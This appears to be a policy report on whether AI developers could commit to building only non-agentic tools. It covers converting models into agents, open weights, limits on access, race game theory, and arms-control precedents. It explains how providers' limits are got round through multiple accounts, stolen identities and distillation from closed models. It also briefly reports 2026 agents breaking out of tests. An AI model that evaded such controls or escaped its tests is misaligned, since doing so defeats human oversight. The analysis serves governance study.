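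The landlord example leaves out some difficulties. Someone has to think of the possible actions, although the program could ask a language model for suggestions. Comparing long plans takes many questions, since three choices at each of ten steps make 59,049 possible plans. Choosing one step at a time takes only 30 questions, but whether a first step leads to the goal depends on what the program does next, so the predictor has to forecast the program's later choices. These problems make the agent less capable, but they don't stop anyone from building it. The tool doesn't have to suggest the conversion, as it does in Armstrong's argument, because its owner can easily think of it.

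### From text predictors to trained agents

Language models went through much the same conversion. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, to predict the next piece of a text. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which the model writes some reasoning and an action, receives the result, and repeats the process.

Auto-GPT followed in March 2023. This free program gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal, then let it write its own task list, search the web and save files. It drew a lot of attention, but no model yet worked well in such a program, and Auto-GPT often got stuck repeating itself and rarely finished a long job.

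Developers then trained models to work in the loop. From about 2024 they used much more reinforcement learning, first on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, and increasingly on long series of actions, such as running a program, reading the error and trying again.

### Scaffold or training

How hard it is to turn a tool into an agent depends on where the agent's ability comes from. If it comes mostly from the scaffold, the program built around the model, then anyone with a good enough scaffold can convert a tool. If it comes mostly from training the model to act, a developer can make conversion harder by leaving out that training.

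A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 68% in a scaffold made for programming and 34% in a general-purpose one. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five scaffolds that all used GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. Only 52 problems were solved by all five, and even the best scaffold missed 37 that at least one other solved.

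But a cheap, simple scaffold can still work well. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares two commercial scaffolds with METR's own. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat a simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of statistical resamples, or about half. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%. METR notes that its tests had no human input, whereas people mostly use the commercial scaffolds interactively and often check the agent's work. Someone who wants an unsupervised agent therefore seems to lose little by using a simple loop.

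Studies that test the same model before and after training it to act show how much the training improves its performance. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such results for two models, and *Agent-RLVR* (2025) and *SWE-Dev* (2025) each report results for one more. All four results below come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems.

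| Model | Before training to act | After |
|---|---|---|
| R2EGym-Agent-32B | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 14.3% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, with Agent-RLVR | 9.4% | 22.4% |
| SWE-Dev-32B | About 7% | 36.6% |

These models could already write code, but they solved few of the problems until developers trained them to act. They are old and weak by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the gain may not carry over to newer models.

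This kind of training can be fairly cheap if a stronger agent already exists. *SWE-Next* (2026) used 3,700 selected records of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini at work to train models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Each run used eight A100 chips, which fit in a single server. A small company could afford this, and a large criminal group probably could too. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) covered a broader range of work, including search and office tasks, and used about 430,000 records. An existing model, GLM-5.2, generated most of them. Training is harder without a stronger agent to copy. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents* reached 39.0% after more than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning.

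A developer can also give a model some of this ability while training it as a tool. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in an "agentless" setup, in which ordinary software sets the order of the steps and the model only supplies the answers. This training made the model better at solving software problems as an agent too. A developer who intends to build only tools may therefore turn a model partly into an agent by accident while trying to make an excellent programming assistant.

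Once a model has learned to act, the ability can carry over to other scaffolds. DeepSeek reports this for its own model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). *PolyWorkBench* (2026) found that another model, GLM-5.1, scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in four scaffolds on long multilingual tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's scores varied much more, from 69.8% to 92.3%.

Converting the leading models of 2026 into agents is therefore cheap, because their developers have already trained them to act. A company that sells one as a chatbot has left out only the scaffold, which is the part a customer can most easily add. Converting a model that has never learned to act costs more, but many organisations could probably afford it. No public evidence shows how capable an agent built from a pure predictor like Scientist AI would be. A tool-only developer gets more protection from not training its model to act than from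 leaving out the scaffold.

### Goals that nobody asked for

A model might also pursue goals that no developer or user gave it. Language models learn mostly from text written by people with goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a model trained only to predict text can pursue a goal described in its input, because it writes roughly what a person with that goal would write next. If the input describes a determined fraudster and a scaffold carries out whatever the model writes, the system will try to commit fraud.

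A goal of this kind usually disappears when the text changes. Many people noticed that early chatbots showed little drive, since they answered a message and then did nothing until the next. It would be more worrying if a model learned a drive that appeared in many contexts, as Bengio and colleagues fear.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that hidden goals should be rare in Scientist AI because its training favours short explanations. Each extra bit of information needed to describe a theory halves its starting probability. A hidden goal that took ten extra bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the start, and a complicated goal would take many more bits.

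This argument works only if the goal doesn't help to explain the data. Goals explain much of what people write, so a model can explain human writing better by learning about them. Scientist AI therefore relies heavily on its records of who said what to attribute those goals to people.

The design also has the Predictor answer each question without any memory of earlier ones, so it can't carry a hidden plan from one question to the next. This doesn't stop someone from deliberately turning the Predictor into an agent, because the landlord's program keeps the memory and includes it in every question.

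### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and end their access. If it publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The company can't supervise those copies or take them back.

In 2026, the best of these open-weight models were roughly four months behind the best closed ones, though on some tests they were very close. Dan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, solved 97.5% of 642 programming tasks in a basic scaffold called mini-swe-agent, while Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% in Claude Code. On the 51 hardest tasks, Kimi K3 solved 45 and Opus 5 solved 50. The full set was too easy to show much difference, and a gap of five tasks is too small to be a good measure of how far behind Kimi K3 was.

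Much smaller models can also act as agents. *Mingbird* (2026) presents a scaffold for models with 2 and 4 billion parameters running locally on Windows. These models are far weaker than Kimi K3, but sending thousands of scam messages may not require a strong model.

If the lag stays at four months, a closed provider's restrictions keep an ability from determined users for about that long. That delay is useful if software companies spend it fixing flaws the new model can find, but it's very little time to pass a law.

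LawZero would face the same problem if it finished Scientist AI. The guardrail runs in the software around the Predictor, so anyone with the Predictor's weights could run it without the guardrail. Publishing the weights would let outsiders examine the Predictor closely, but would also make it easy to convert into an agent.

### The planning overhang

Better tools could make later agents more dangerous, even if everyone used the tools safely in the meantime. An agent that can consult an excellent planning tool doesn't need to plan well by itself. Many people who worried about AI expected the first agents to plan poorly, which would have given people time to learn from those agents' mistakes before more capable ones arrived. Good planning tools might remove that time. If developers improve the tools for ten years and someone then builds an agent, it can use all of that progress from its first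 day. This stock of unused ability is a "planning overhang", by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers already exist when someone discovers how to use them.

Some improvements in tools would help these agents more than they help people. Suppose a person's plans succeed 60% of the time and an agent's own plans succeed 20% of the time. If the success rate of a tool's plans rises from 20% to 60%, the person gains little, but an agent that uses the tool triples its success rate. Further improvement to 80% helps both. Safety research that makes a weak tool more reliable could therefore benefit agents most.

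One proposed response is to develop agents faster and planning tools more slowly, so that the first troublesome agents have weaker tools to use. Dangerous agents would then be weaker but arrive sooner, which is a poor trade if governments could have used the lost time to prevent or prepare for them. Strong tools also help people defend against agents.

The overhang has probably been small so far because developers have quickly put new language models into loops, so tools and agents have improved together. But the longer a tool-only rule held while tools kept improving, the more capable the first illegal agent would be, so the rule would need stronger enforcement each year. Aguirre's idea of making general models deliberately bad at planning would reduce the overhang.

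### Limits on access

Providers can make it harder to turn a tool into an agent by limiting how many questions users can ask, checking users' identities and keeping models on the providers' own computers. All of these measures also cause problems for ordinary users.

The landlord's program submits three questions about success at each step, so 1,000 steps take 3,000 questions. A limit of 200 questions a day would stretch the job to 15 days. A delay that long would stop an agent that has to break into a computer within minutes, but the landlord has a month. The limit would also make a chemist wait 25 days for toxicity estimates for 5,000 molecules. It wouldn't stop a user who asks for a complete plan, because that takes only one question.

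People can also get round a limit by opening more accounts. With 15 accounts, the landlord's 3,000 questions would take a day. Identity checks would make this harder and help a provider keep out someone it had banned, though criminals could still use stolen identities or pay others to open accounts. The checks would also exclude people without the right documents and discourage those who want to ask privately about an illness or a violent partner. The provider would also hold a list of names and questions that thieves would want to steal.

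A provider that hosts a model can look for signs that a customer is running it in a loop, such as thousands of similar questions with a growing record attached. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests checking the risk of each question as well as each answer. But one step of a harmful plan can look innocent, so the provider may have to read a long series of a customer's questions, which lawyers and doctors have good reasons to object to. A hospital may not be allowed to send patient records to another company, and a clinic with a poor internet connection may need a model it can run on site.

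Hosting also doesn't stop people from copying a model's skills. *SWE-Next* trained its models on records of two closed models' work. It used 3,700 records of at most 40 steps each, for a maximum of 148,000 steps. If each step counted as a question, one account asking 200 a day would need about two years to collect that many, but 100 accounts could do it in just over a week.

A provider could give hospitals and universities higher limits after checking who they are, so the limits would mostly inconvenience individuals and small firms. Those customers could switch to an open-weight model without such limits, so a provider acting alone would lose honest customers without doing much to stop a determined user. A law could require every provider to apply the same limits, but inspectors would still have trouble telling a tool from an agent and couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

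## What models of technology races say about restraint

A developer deciding whether to build only tools has to guess what its rivals will build, and they have to make the same guess about it. In game theory, the mathematics of such choices, even a very simple game can show when restraint lasts without enforcement, and when it collapses although every player would have preferred that everyone hold back.

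### Two developers and one prize

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 10. Each decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to build a tool or an agent. The rules are:

- Two tools or two agents are evenly matched, so each developer can expect 5 if nothing goes wrong.
- An agent beats a tool 90% of the time, which is a bigger advantage than agents have shown in most fields so far.
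- Each agent has a probability p of causing a disaster, independently of the other. A disaster costs both developers 10 and destroys the market, so nobody gets the prize.

In this model, each agent has an independent probability p of causing a disaster, in which case both developers lose 10. If only one developer builds an agent, it gets 9 on average when there is no disaster, so it can expect 9(1 − p) − 10p, or 9 − 19p. The other developer, which builds a tool, gets 1 when there is no disaster and can expect 1 − 11p. If both build agents, they avoid disaster with probability (1 − p)² and get 5 each on average when they do, so each can expect 15(1 − p)² − 10.

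| Risk from each agent (p) | Each developer, if both build tools | Agent builder facing a tool | Tool builder facing an agent | Each developer, if both build agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5 | 7.1 | −0.1 | 2.15 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 4.25 | −1.75 | −1.56 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 1.4 | −3.4 | −4.6 |

At a risk of 0.10, an agent is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore build agents and expect 2.15 each, although they could have had 5 each if both had built tools. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the same structure that *Against racing to AGI* finds in the case for racing. It persists even at a risk of 0.20, when two agents have a 36% chance of causing a disaster and each developer expects to lose 0.4, because neither developer can do better by switching to a tool on its own.

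At a risk of 0.25, each developer does best by copying its rival. If both build tools, neither gains by switching to an agent, because it would get 4.25 instead of 5. The same is true if both build agents, since switching to a tool would increase a developer's loss from 1.56 to 1.75. The outcome therefore depends on trust, and a developer should build a tool if it thinks its rival has at least a 20% chance of doing the same. At a risk of 0.22, it would need to be 75% sure.

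At 0.40, building a tool is better even when the competitor builds an agent. The tool builder expects to lose 3.4, but it would expect to lose 4.6 if it built an agent too, because a second agent would add so much danger.

Comparing the payoffs gives the boundaries between these cases. Both sides choosing tools is stable when 5 ≥ 9 − 19p, so p must be at least about 0.21. Both sides choosing agents is stable when 15(1 − p)² − 10 ≥ 1 − 11p, so p must be at most about 0.27. In this game, trust therefore matters only in the narrow range between those values, though other payoffs would widen or move it.

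More realistic models have the same three zones. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms keep adjusting their speed while safety improves at a fixed rate. Both firms are in danger whenever the more advanced one advances beyond what is safe. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, either racing or restraint can be stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high. Higher current earnings also favour restraint, since a disaster would end them.

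Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines trust, defined as confidence that the other firm is rational. Firms with little trust always race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster, and with high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely. Firms in this model immediately see when a rival stops, and they keep earning money from their existing technology. A real developer that stopped at non-agentic tools might also lose its existing customers.

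### Disagreement about the risk

Nobody knows p, and developers estimate it differently. Suppose one developer puts it at 0.10 and the other at 0.40, and each knows the other's estimate. The first builds an agent and the second builds a tool. The second developer has then given up most of its chance at the market without preventing the agent it feared from being built.

If the second developer's estimate is 0.25 instead, it also builds an agent. It would have been willing to build a tool alongside a cautious rival, but it knows that this rival will build an agent. One confident developer can therefore start a race that the other didn't want. The opposite can happen if the estimates are 0.25 and 0.40, because the more worried developer will build a tool regardless, so the other can safely do the same.

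The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is overconfident. If each has an independent 20% chance of estimating the risk below 0.21, the chance that at least one does so is 36% with two developers and 67% with five. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may determine the outcome.

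Each developer may also believe that its own system is the safe one. Suppose both think their own agent has a 0.10 risk and the rival's has a 0.40 risk. Each would then build an agent whatever the other did, and would expect to lose 1.9, whereas each would have expected to gain 5 if both had built tools. Sharing test results could correct such beliefs, but it helps restraint only if the results show a high enough risk. If the developers came to agree that the risk was 0.10, for example, they would still race.

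### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI succeeds with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

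A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when

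s = μ / (e × n),

up to a maximum of 1. Teams therefore take fewer precautions when they have more rivals or dislike them more.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. If μ is 2, so that capability can matter up to twice as much as dropping all precautions, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
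|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities is dangerous in their model, because teams can use it to see when cutting corners would help them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

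Two of these patterns have exceptions. When capability matters less and enmity is low, full information can be safer than private information. For two teams with μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 42% with full information and 56% if each team knows only its own capability. Adding teams can also slightly reduce the danger when capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

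A tool-only rule would count as a high level of safety in this model. Following it would put a team at little disadvantage if skill mattered much more than whether a system can act, but at a large disadvantage if agency gave a big head start. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards methods that give little reward for taking risks. They also recommend merging teams and building trust between them.

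Armstrong's result that information can make a race more dangerous seems to conflict with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where hiding new capabilities until release makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong's teams choose their safety once, so information helps them compete but doesn't let them respond to a broken promise, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see. Inspectors might keep the benefit of information with less of the danger by confirming that a developer is following a rule without revealing how far ahead of its rivals it is.

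### The suicide region

Investment theory gives another reason to expect caution. When a decision is irreversible and its outcome is uncertain, the option to wait is valuable, and normally more so as the possible loss grows. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger possible loss does not make waiting more valuable if a rival's failure would hurt a developer as much as its own.

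Suppose deploying an advanced AI costs 10 and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe. If it is safe, whoever deploys first gets its full value, V. If it isn't, both developers lose 100. The leader's expected payoff is 0.8V − 20 − 10, and the follower's is −20. Both payoffs include the expected loss of 20 from disaster, so it cancels out when a developer compares leading with following.

Leading is better than following if V is above 12.5, but is profitable only if V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". If V is 30, for example, the leader expects to lose 6, but goes ahead because it would expect to lose 20 by following.

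Making the disaster ten times as damaging doesn't discourage anyone. The point at which leading beats following stays at 12.5, while the point at which leading becomes profitable rises to 262.5, so the suicide region between them gets much larger. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive if its rival also refrains, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

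But Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would be worth 0 to each developer in this example. Tan defends this by saying that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default. He contrasts his model with one from RAND by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice developers face before a race starts. They found that restraint can be stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The suicide region therefore describes what happens after developers have stopped expecting restraint from one another, but it doesn't show that they must stop expecting it.

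Tan's model and the worked game also differ on whether holding back makes the world safer. In the worked game, a second agent adds a second chance of disaster, so a high enough risk deters a developer even if its rival goes ahead. Tan assumes one deployment with the same risk whoever makes it, so holding back doesn't reduce the risk if a rival goes ahead. His assumption fits a single system that gives its owner control over everyone else, while the worked game fits a market in which several companies release agents within months of each other.

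The assumption is especially important when developers think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose a developer believes its AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 70%. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 100, deploying first reduces its expected loss from 30 to 20, so it would deploy even an AI that was otherwise worth nothing to it. Tan calls this benefit the "saviour premium" and sees the same reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. A developer who fears disaster more has a bigger premium and so a stronger reason to hurry. But most of the premium disappears if the rival will still release its own system a few months later.

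Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race much, because it would only change people's estimate of a cost that cancels out. The pauses of 2026 only partly fit this prediction. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down after their agents broke out of tests, but only for weeks at a time.

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is for the winner to share the prize. In this example, a planner who counted both developers' losses would wait until V reached 62.5. A developer would wait that long too if the loser were guaranteed 40% of V.

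Tan's other proposal is to make developers put up a deposit before deployment, which they would lose if they released a system without an independent safety certificate. Tan calculates that the deposit should be twice the cost of the disaster to each developer, or 200 here. In his formula, however, developers lose the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, whereas in his description they lose it for any uncertified release. If they were certain to lose it for an uncertified release, a deposit of 40 would be enough. Tan accepts that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still make developers wait longer.

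### An experiment with people

All these models assume that players calculate their best choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people actually play. Their game derives from the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careful teams pay for safety and move more slowly.

The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. They paired participants and told each to act as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more for that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

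A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round could lose all their earnings. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Losers always kept their small earnings from each round.

Participants chose Unsafe about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference. A test of each person's willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices.

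The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how people behaved in the first two. Its members played less safely than those in the other groups, by about 0.3 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. But 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% and 43% in the other groups. Once the researchers accounted for factors such as country and for earlier moves, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

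The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people did next. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. The researchers had not planned this comparison. In another analysis, which accounted for some pairs being riskier overall than others, the effect was smaller and just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

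The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Being behind made people more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the pattern seemed to disappear or reverse. A more cautious reading is that people tended to respond to the other player's risky choices with their own, and that falling behind may have added to this tendency.

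The rules also made Unsafe very tempting. In a nine-round race against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing everything even at the 90% maximum. At the 10% maximum, two players who always chose Unsafe would earn slightly more on average than two who always chose Safe.

Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their game was short and simple, and that the risk fell only on the player who took it. The experiment therefore doesn't test Tan's claim about shared disasters, but it does suggest that people pay more attention to their rivals than to the size of the risk. That would help sustain restraint while everybody keeps to it, but weaken it once somebody stops.

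In a companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models followed no common strategy, and some recalled the rules well but kept poor track of the race, so their choices are not a good substitute for human ones.

### More than two developers

Most of these models have two players, but several companies and at least two governments are competing over AI. In the worked game, adding rivals makes restraint harder because each developer can expect a smaller share of the prize from restraint. If a lone agent builder still wins 90% of the time, the lowest risk at which everyone will stick to tools rises from 0.21 with two developers to 0.30 with three and 0.37 with five.

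In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It starts from an AI Futures Project scenario in which three companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

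| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all companies | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |

The 75% is an assumption, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three companies would race at the assumed speed. The best common rule would also limit them to spending 0.06% of their computing power on improving AI, which is hard to imagine any company accepting. The direction of the results is therefore more useful than the exact numbers. If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. With a smaller prize, slight restraint by one company could even make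 its rivals speed up.

### Partial verification

Inspections can deter cheating without catching every case. Suppose the two developers in the worked game agree to build tools, and one that secretly builds an agent risks being discovered before it can do any harm and left with nothing. At a disaster risk of 0.10, keeping the agreement is worth 5 and cheating would be worth 7.1 if it were never discovered, so a 30% chance of discovery is enough to deter both from cheating. If a developer caught cheating also had to pay a fine of 5, a chance of about 17% would be enough.

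*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a similar penalty, in which customers refuse the products of a team found to have ignored safety. Discovering the violation in time is hard, because a developer that already has a capable model can turn it into an agent in an afternoon. Tan adds that inspections may slow a race early on but speed it up near the end if they reveal that one side is about to win.

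Inspectors also have to check how fast companies are developing AI, not only what they do for safety. In Gan's model, making every company devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, and the drop would be larger if the companies didn't respond by racing faster. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit, to leave the race as fast as before.

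### Shared prizes

Competitors have less to lose if the winner shares the prize. In the worked game at a risk of 0.10, it is stable for both competitors to build tools if the winner gives the loser at least 29% of the prize. Above about 31%, building a tool is the better choice even if the other competitor builds an agent. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses Armstrong and colleagues' model to study promises by companies to share exceptional profits from AI.

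A promise to share the prize does little good if the loser can't enforce it. A court could make an ordinary company pay, but it might have no power over a company or country whose AI had given it control over everyone else. In Tan's model, this is the situation where sharing the prize matters most.

Companies could share knowledge instead of money. If every company in Gan's model publishes its discoveries immediately, nobody can get ahead, and they all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would keep some results secret or publish them late. Published methods would also reach foreign rivals and anyone else who wanted to build an agent.

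### Tools that keep pace

The worked game fixes the agent's chance of beating a tool at 90%, but better tools could reduce it. At a disaster risk of 0.10, both sides using tools is stable if an agent would beat a tool no more than two-thirds of the time. Making tools more competitive could therefore protect restraint even if they never quite matched agents.

Developers who see little danger will stick with tools only if tools are much closer to agents in performance. At a risk of 0.01, a developer would want to switch once an agent would win more than about 51.5% of the time. Tools are probably close enough already in weather forecasting, but probably not in AI research.

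## Weapons that states limited or renounced

Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that all of them could build, although a state that kept its word might lose a war to one that cheated. This makes arms control the hardest test of whether a tool-only rule could last. The cases below, on biological, nuclear, naval, laser and autonomous weapons, cover what states gave up, how useful they thought it was, who could check compliance, who cheated and what happened in the end.

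States may have accepted many of these agreements because they didn't much want the weapons. In the race models, this would mean that the forbidden option offered so little advantage that states lost almost nothing by giving it up. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people rely on this explanation too readily. A weapon that nobody built leaves few traces, so later generations tend to assume it would never have worked. Maas finds that states sometimes did drop a weapon because it seemed unworkable or too expensive, but in a few cases they did so because they were worried about the risks, their treaty commitments or public opinion.

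One of his examples is the physicist Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The example fits the sceptic's explanation fairly well, because a country with thousands of ordinary hydrogen bombs had little use for it.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, such as vaccines. He extended the decision to toxins the following February. No treaty required this, and Nixon didn't wait for the Soviet Union to do the same.

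Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had persuaded American military scientists that biological weapons could harm people across a very large area. But the effects depended on the weather, and an epidemic could spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that American research would mainly help poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Because the United States had the best expensive weapons, it had good reason to want nobody to have a cheap alternative. A leading AI company has no such reason to give up agents, which are among its most valuable products.

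The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans making or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep a dangerous germ to develop a vaccine, so whether it is breaking the rule can depend on its purpose. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

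The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes set up in the early 1970s, ran much of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people in all. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the laboratory but couldn't prove it, and in the 1980s Meselson himself found the Soviet explanation plausible.

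Other governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. That year Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk, and they found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The Soviet Union had broken the treaty the whole time it was a member, and the other members never caught it through the treaty's procedures.

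Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement, saying that the inspections would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. The convention remains in force without inspectors, and almost every country belongs to it.

The sceptic's explanation fits Nixon's decision fairly well but the Soviet one badly. Both countries had nuclear weapons, yet the United States decided that biological weapons added little, while the Soviet Union spent heavily on them for two decades. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the American renunciation was a trick. If a rival doesn't believe in a country's restraint, that restraint can't make the rival less likely to race, as *Against racing to AGI* suggests it could.

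### The Baruch Plan and the test ban

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative in the United Nations talks on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the mines. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no government could veto.

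Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied a few days later that states should ban and destroy the bombs first and agree on controls afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Both considered the weapon useful, and the Soviet Union was already working on its own. The plan failed in the Security Council, so the Soviet Union broke no agreement when it tested a bomb in 1949.

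The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, the American report behind Baruch's plan, is closer to a tool-only rule than anything that followed. It divided atomic work into "safe" activities, such as using radioactive materials in medicine, which countries could carry out themselves, and "dangerous" ones, which only the international authority could carry out. The report argued that inspections would be too weak if rival countries still ran their own dangerous plants. Every dangerous activity required uranium or thorium, whereas a chatbot and an agent can run on the same chips.

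A more modest form of restraint began in 1958, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. The pause had no inspections and lasted almost three years. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed testing and carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest man-made explosion ever. It had clearly prepared for them during the pause. The United States had prepared much less and needed months to restart its main programme of tests.

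In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Foreign aircraft and monitoring stations could detect these tests, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Small underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted more inspections on Soviet territory than the Soviet Union would allow, so the treaty left underground tests legal.

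No member is known to have deliberately set off a bomb in the atmosphere after that. But both superpowers went on testing underground until the early 1990s, and France and China, which hadn't signed, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but didn't stop anyone from designing better bombs. The sceptic is largely right here, since the signatories gave up a way of testing that they could replace.

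### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought of how many might soon have them, but the numbers he gave turned out to be much too high.

| Year | Nuclear states Kennedy feared | Nuclear states in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 10 | Five, and probably Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | The same six, and India, which had tested a device |
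| 2026 | No forecast | Nine |

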